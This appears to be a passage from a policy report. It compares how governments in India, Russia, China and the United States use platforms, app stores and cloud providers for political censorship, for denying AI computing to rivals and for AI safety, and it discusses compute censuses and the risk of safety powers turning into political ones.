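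The Indian case also shows how little time a company may have to resist. Platforms there must now remove material within three hours of an official order. In *India cracks down on satirists for turning its prime minister into a punch line* (Khandekar, 2026), the technology lawyer Akash Karmakar puts the chance of getting a court to intervene within that time at "0.00%". The account's owner, Prateek Sharma, later went to court, and the Delhi High Court told X to restore the account but kept the posts named in the order blocked.

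### Why the difference may be smaller

Some safety targets are as easy to spot as political ones such as newspapers. A $160 million training run shows up on the cloud provider's bill, and most of the nudify apps that campaigners reported had advertised themselves openly. When San Francisco named 13 apps, Apple and Google acted on nearly all of them within about two days.

Companies also have less commercial reason to resist a safety demand that the public supports than to resist censorship. Weibo held back from stricter censorship partly because it would have driven users to Tencent. Few people would abandon an iPhone because its app store had no nudify apps. The attorneys general of California and South Carolina, who are politically far apart, have both pressed companies to act against deepfake pornography.

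Russia's experience suggests that censors don't find intermediaries especially reliable either. Before 2019, each internet provider blocked the websites on an official blacklist itself. A law that took effect in November 2019 made providers install government-controlled filtering equipment, which lets the regulator, Roskomnadzor, block or slow traffic directly. The government probably would not have needed this equipment if the providers had been good enough censors. Providers still had some room to disobey. In August 2024 Roskomnadzor reportedly told them to stop sending traffic around the equipment, after some had tried to make YouTube faster for their customers. Providers that repeatedly break the rules now risk criminal charges, with up to three years in prison.

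Chatbots also weaken the censor's advantage in visibility. An official can put a newspaper on a list, but can't list every way a user might ask a chatbot about a forbidden subject. So China tests each model on a sample of questions, as a safety regulator might test one for help with weapons. The political test is easier to write, because asking about a banned protest doesn't require expertise in biology or chemistry.

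Safety rules can also be more precise than censorship rules. A supplier can calculate whether a data centre exceeds the 12,000,000 TPP limit in the American rule of November 2026. India's rules for digital media, by contrast, define news as "newly received or noteworthy content", especially about recent events of a mainly "socio-political, economic or cultural nature". In March 2026 the government proposed extending its oversight of news publishers to ordinary users who post such material. Amnesty International argues in its *Submission on Draft Amendments to the Information Technology* (2026) Rules that the definition could cover almost anything a user writes.

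The American rule's precision is a weaker argument for using the method for safety than it seems. The rule aims to deny access to computing power, and counting chips is enough for that. But computing power is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, so a safety rule based on FLOP could be just as precise and still miss a smaller model that is good at hacking.

### Comparing the three aims

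The table has one case for each aim: China's registered chatbots for political control, the November 2026 rule for denial, and nudify apps in the American app stores for safety.

| | Political control | Denial to rivals | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility of the target | High for named apps, people and topics; lower for what users ask a chatbot | High for large orders under a company's real name; low behind front companies | High for open apps and huge training runs; low for disguised apps and private misuse |
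| Tolerance of error | Wrongful blocks cost the government little, and it can live with leaks | Small leaks matter little, but lost sales hurt the country's own companies | Wrongful blocks harm people the government should protect; one miss can matter greatly if the harm is catastrophic |
| Target's alternatives | VPNs and downloaded models, which most people don't bother with | Smuggled chips, domestic chips and many small rentals | Other stores, websites and open-weight models |
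| Intermediary's motives | Strong fear of losing its licence, against some fear of losing users | Strong fear of losing future chips, against large sales | Weak until a penalty looks likely, with little revenue at stake |
| Measured result | DeepSeek's model refused 36% of 145 political questions; American models refused under 3% | One firm's early count puts delayed or cancelled AI cloud business at $12.58 billion | Three months after officials named 13 apps, testers posing as 13-year-olds downloaded 135 |

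The bottom row compares very different amounts of effort, which may explain why it seems to favour political control and denial. Chinese companies need a filing number before they can open a chatbot to the public, and a data centre that breaks the American rule may be unable to buy new chips, whereas San Francisco sent two letters. The three results also measure different things: refusals by a model, changes in business, and apps that got through.

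A fairer comparison would keep the government and the intermediaries the same and change only the aim. China's companion-app rules of July 2026 come close because they use much the same system of filings and app-store checks to protect children. The big companies shut down lawful characters along with risky ones, while the smaller apps that journalists tested failed to protect minors reliably. So even a government with great power over its companies got both wrongful blocking and gaps in protection when the aim was safety. However, the main test took place a day before the rules took effect, and some of those apps may have improved since.

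The denial case resembles the censor's, because in both the government only needs to keep a total down. So the method's performance depends less on whether officials call the purpose security or safety than on whether reducing a total is enough to succeed. The method should work fairly well against fake nudes, if governments enforce the rules seriously, but badly for stopping a single terrorist from getting help from a chatbot.

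### Which governments have AI computing within reach?

A government can more easily give orders to cloud providers whose data centres are on its territory. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins counted the "cloud regions" of six large providers, three American and three Chinese, in October 2023. A cloud region is a group of connected data centres in one area, and customers choose which region runs their work. The providers had 187 regions in 39 countries. Of these, 101 regions in 30 countries offered the Nvidia chips most useful for AI, including 27 in China and 22 in the United States.

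| Group | Members | Chips on offer | What the government could do through these providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Compute North" | The US, China and 15 others, including Japan, India, the UK and France | At least some A100s or H100s, suited to training | Require checks before a company trains a model, and before it runs one |
| "Compute South" | 13, including Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Switzerland | Only older V100s, better suited to running finished models | Decide which models companies may run locally |
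| "Compute Desert" | Every other country | None | Neither |

The census counts cloud regions but not the number of chips in each. China had more AI regions than the United States, but most of China's offered the V100, which Nvidia launched in 2017. Eight American regions offered the H100, the most powerful chip counted, and the only other region that did was in the Netherlands. Providers keep the number of chips in each region secret, though the experts Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed generally expected American regions to have more. The census also leaves out Google's own AI chips and clusters that companies build for themselves. Meta alone had announced an investment in 340,000 advanced Nvidia chips, hundreds of times the 750 or so that trigger the November 2026 rule.

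A 2025 update covered nine providers, three of them European. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that the update found 132 AI regions in 33 countries, 24 of which had hardware for training. The United States had 26 of the regions, China 22 and the European Union 27. Brazil was the only country in South America with any, and South Africa the only one in Africa. The two counts used different lists of providers, so comparing them doesn't show how quickly AI computing is spreading.

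A cloud provider must obey the laws of its home country as well as those of the country where its data centre stands, so location alone doesn't determine who is in charge. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, for example, American police can demand data from an American company wherever it stores the data. By the strictest definition in the 2025 study, a country controls its computing only if domestic companies run the data centres on its territory. Among the providers studied, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries met that test. Brazil could require an American provider in São Paulo to check what models its customers run, but the provider could respond by leaving.

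Almost any government with a market that Apple or Google wants to keep can ask the company to remove a news app, but only a few can demand checks on a large training run. None of the six providers in the 2023 census offered AI computing in Russia, yet Roskomnadzor got Apple to remove VPN apps from the Russian store. India had three AI regions, but its power over X and Meta comes mainly from its large number of internet users.

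This is perhaps the strongest reason to expect the method to spread faster as a tool of political control. Safety rules could still protect people outside the countries that make them. If developers train most of the powerful models in a few places, rules there could determine which models reach everyone else, a point Lehdonvirta and colleagues make about the "Compute North". People in other countries would then depend on rules they had no part in writing.

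### Can safety powers turn into political ones?

Function creep is the use of a power or a set of records for something other than its original purpose. The US cloud proposal is a mild example, because officials took a scheme meant to stop hackers and added a duty to report AI training. The proposal never took effect, so nobody could use it for political control. India and Russia are more worrying examples.

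#### India's deepfake rule

In February 2026 India amended its rules for online platforms, and news reports presented the change as a measure on generative AI. *India tightens AI rules for social media platforms* (Hairsine, 2026) describes a duty to label AI content clearly. The amendment also cut the time platforms have to obey an official takedown order from 36 hours to three. *36-hr takedown window cut to 3 hrs* (ThePrint, 2026) links the new limit to deepfakes, but the limit applies to any material that a government or court order covers, including real photographs and jokes.

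Officials have since had many political posts blocked. Human Rights Watch's *India Proposed Rules to Expand Online Censorship* (2026) reports that since February X has told scores of users that their posts were blocked in India, and that many of these posts were satire or came from opposition politicians. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ) reports that Meta blocked three news outlets' Facebook pages after government directives. It also says that platforms that miss the three-hour limit risk losing their safe harbour.

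The deepfake rule isn't to blame for all of this. The blocks that users reported in March rested on an older power, section 69A of the Information Technology Act, according to Verfassungsblog's *Blocked Without Explanation* (2026). Meta's figures also show restrictions in India rising steeply from January 2024, two years before the amendment. The clearest evidence of creep is the text of the rule. Public worry about deepfakes helped to justify a deadline that applied to all speech from the first day, so officials didn't have to stretch the rule later.

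#### Russia's hosting register

A Russian law of 2023 is closer to the identity checks proposed for AI. Its official purpose was to protect website owners from attacks that flood a site with traffic, Interfax (2024) reports. According to *New legislative changes in IT regulation in Russia in July 2023* (2023), a summary by the law firm ALRUD, the law requires hosting companies to verify their customers' identities and join a register that Roskomnadzor monitors, and from February 2024 it bars unregistered companies from operating.

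According to Gorodissky, another law firm, hosts on the register must cooperate with the Federal Security Service on surveillance and investigations and suppress access to "extremist" websites. Russia has designated Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, as an extremist organisation, so the word covers more than terrorism. Someone who rents a server to publish an opposition website now has to identify themselves to a company that must help the security service.

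The US proposal started from a similar worry about attacks and also required providers to identify customers, though only foreign ones. The Russian version became a tool of political control mostly because it was combined with a duty to suppress websites, security service access to the records, and a lack of courts willing to rule against the state. So far there is no documented case of a government using an identity check designed for AI safety for political ends, but hardly any government has operated one.

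Checks introduced for political control can also serve safety. China first required app stores to check filings and assessments mainly to control what AI could say and show, and it now uses the same checks to protect children from companion apps.

#### Limits that people have proposed

Egan and Heim propose that providers collect as little as possible. A provider can tell from a customer's order whether the order will cross the computing threshold, so it never needs to look at the code or data. Heim and colleagues note that providers usually design their systems so that they can't inspect what customers store. But some technical records could still reveal details of a customer's data, even if the provider keeps a promise not to read files.

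This limit conflicts with the safety aim. Egan and Heim concede that a provider can ask how a customer will use the computing but will struggle to check the answer. Such records will be of little help to an official who wants to know whether a training run is dangerous, so the official will have a reason to ask for more.

Critics of the 2024 proposal thought even the basic records were dangerous. ITIF warned that collecting and sharing customer information would create new privacy risks. Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024), a submission by an American advocacy group, argued that the checks threatened online free speech. These objections are strong against a rule that covers every foreign customer, since a dissident abroad who rents a cheap server would have to give a name. They are much weaker against a scheme that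 covers only the largest training runs, because publishing a blog does not require thousands of chips. But officials can lower the threshold for such a scheme, and the November 2026 limit is already far lower than a government would need to find the largest training runs.

Procedural safeguards can restrain officials where a threshold can't. The Institute for Security and Technology wanted the government to set minimum requirements for providers' own anti-abuse programmes, and to give providers due process before revoking an exemption based on such a programme. This would protect the provider but not its customers. Amnesty International asks for independent or judicial oversight of content decisions, which would protect users directly.

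India has had such safeguards since 2015, when its Supreme Court ruled in *Shreya Singhal* that a blocking order needs written reasons, approval by a senior official, notice to the user where possible and a review committee. Courts have also suspended several later rules, including one that would have let a government unit decide which posts about the government were false. But officials can now bypass the safeguards on blocking orders by sending takedown notices through the Sahyog portal, which the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, calls "procedurally simpler, faster".

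The draft rules of March 2026 would widen that second route. To keep its safe harbour, a platform would have to follow any written advisory or guideline from the IT ministry about the platform's duties under the rules. An advisory like the short-lived one on untested AI models in 2024 would then be much harder to ignore. The draft requires each advisory to name its legal basis and to be consistent with the act. Amnesty International objects that the draft doesn't require the ministry to publish its advisories, so a user whose post is removed might never learn which instruction the platform was following.
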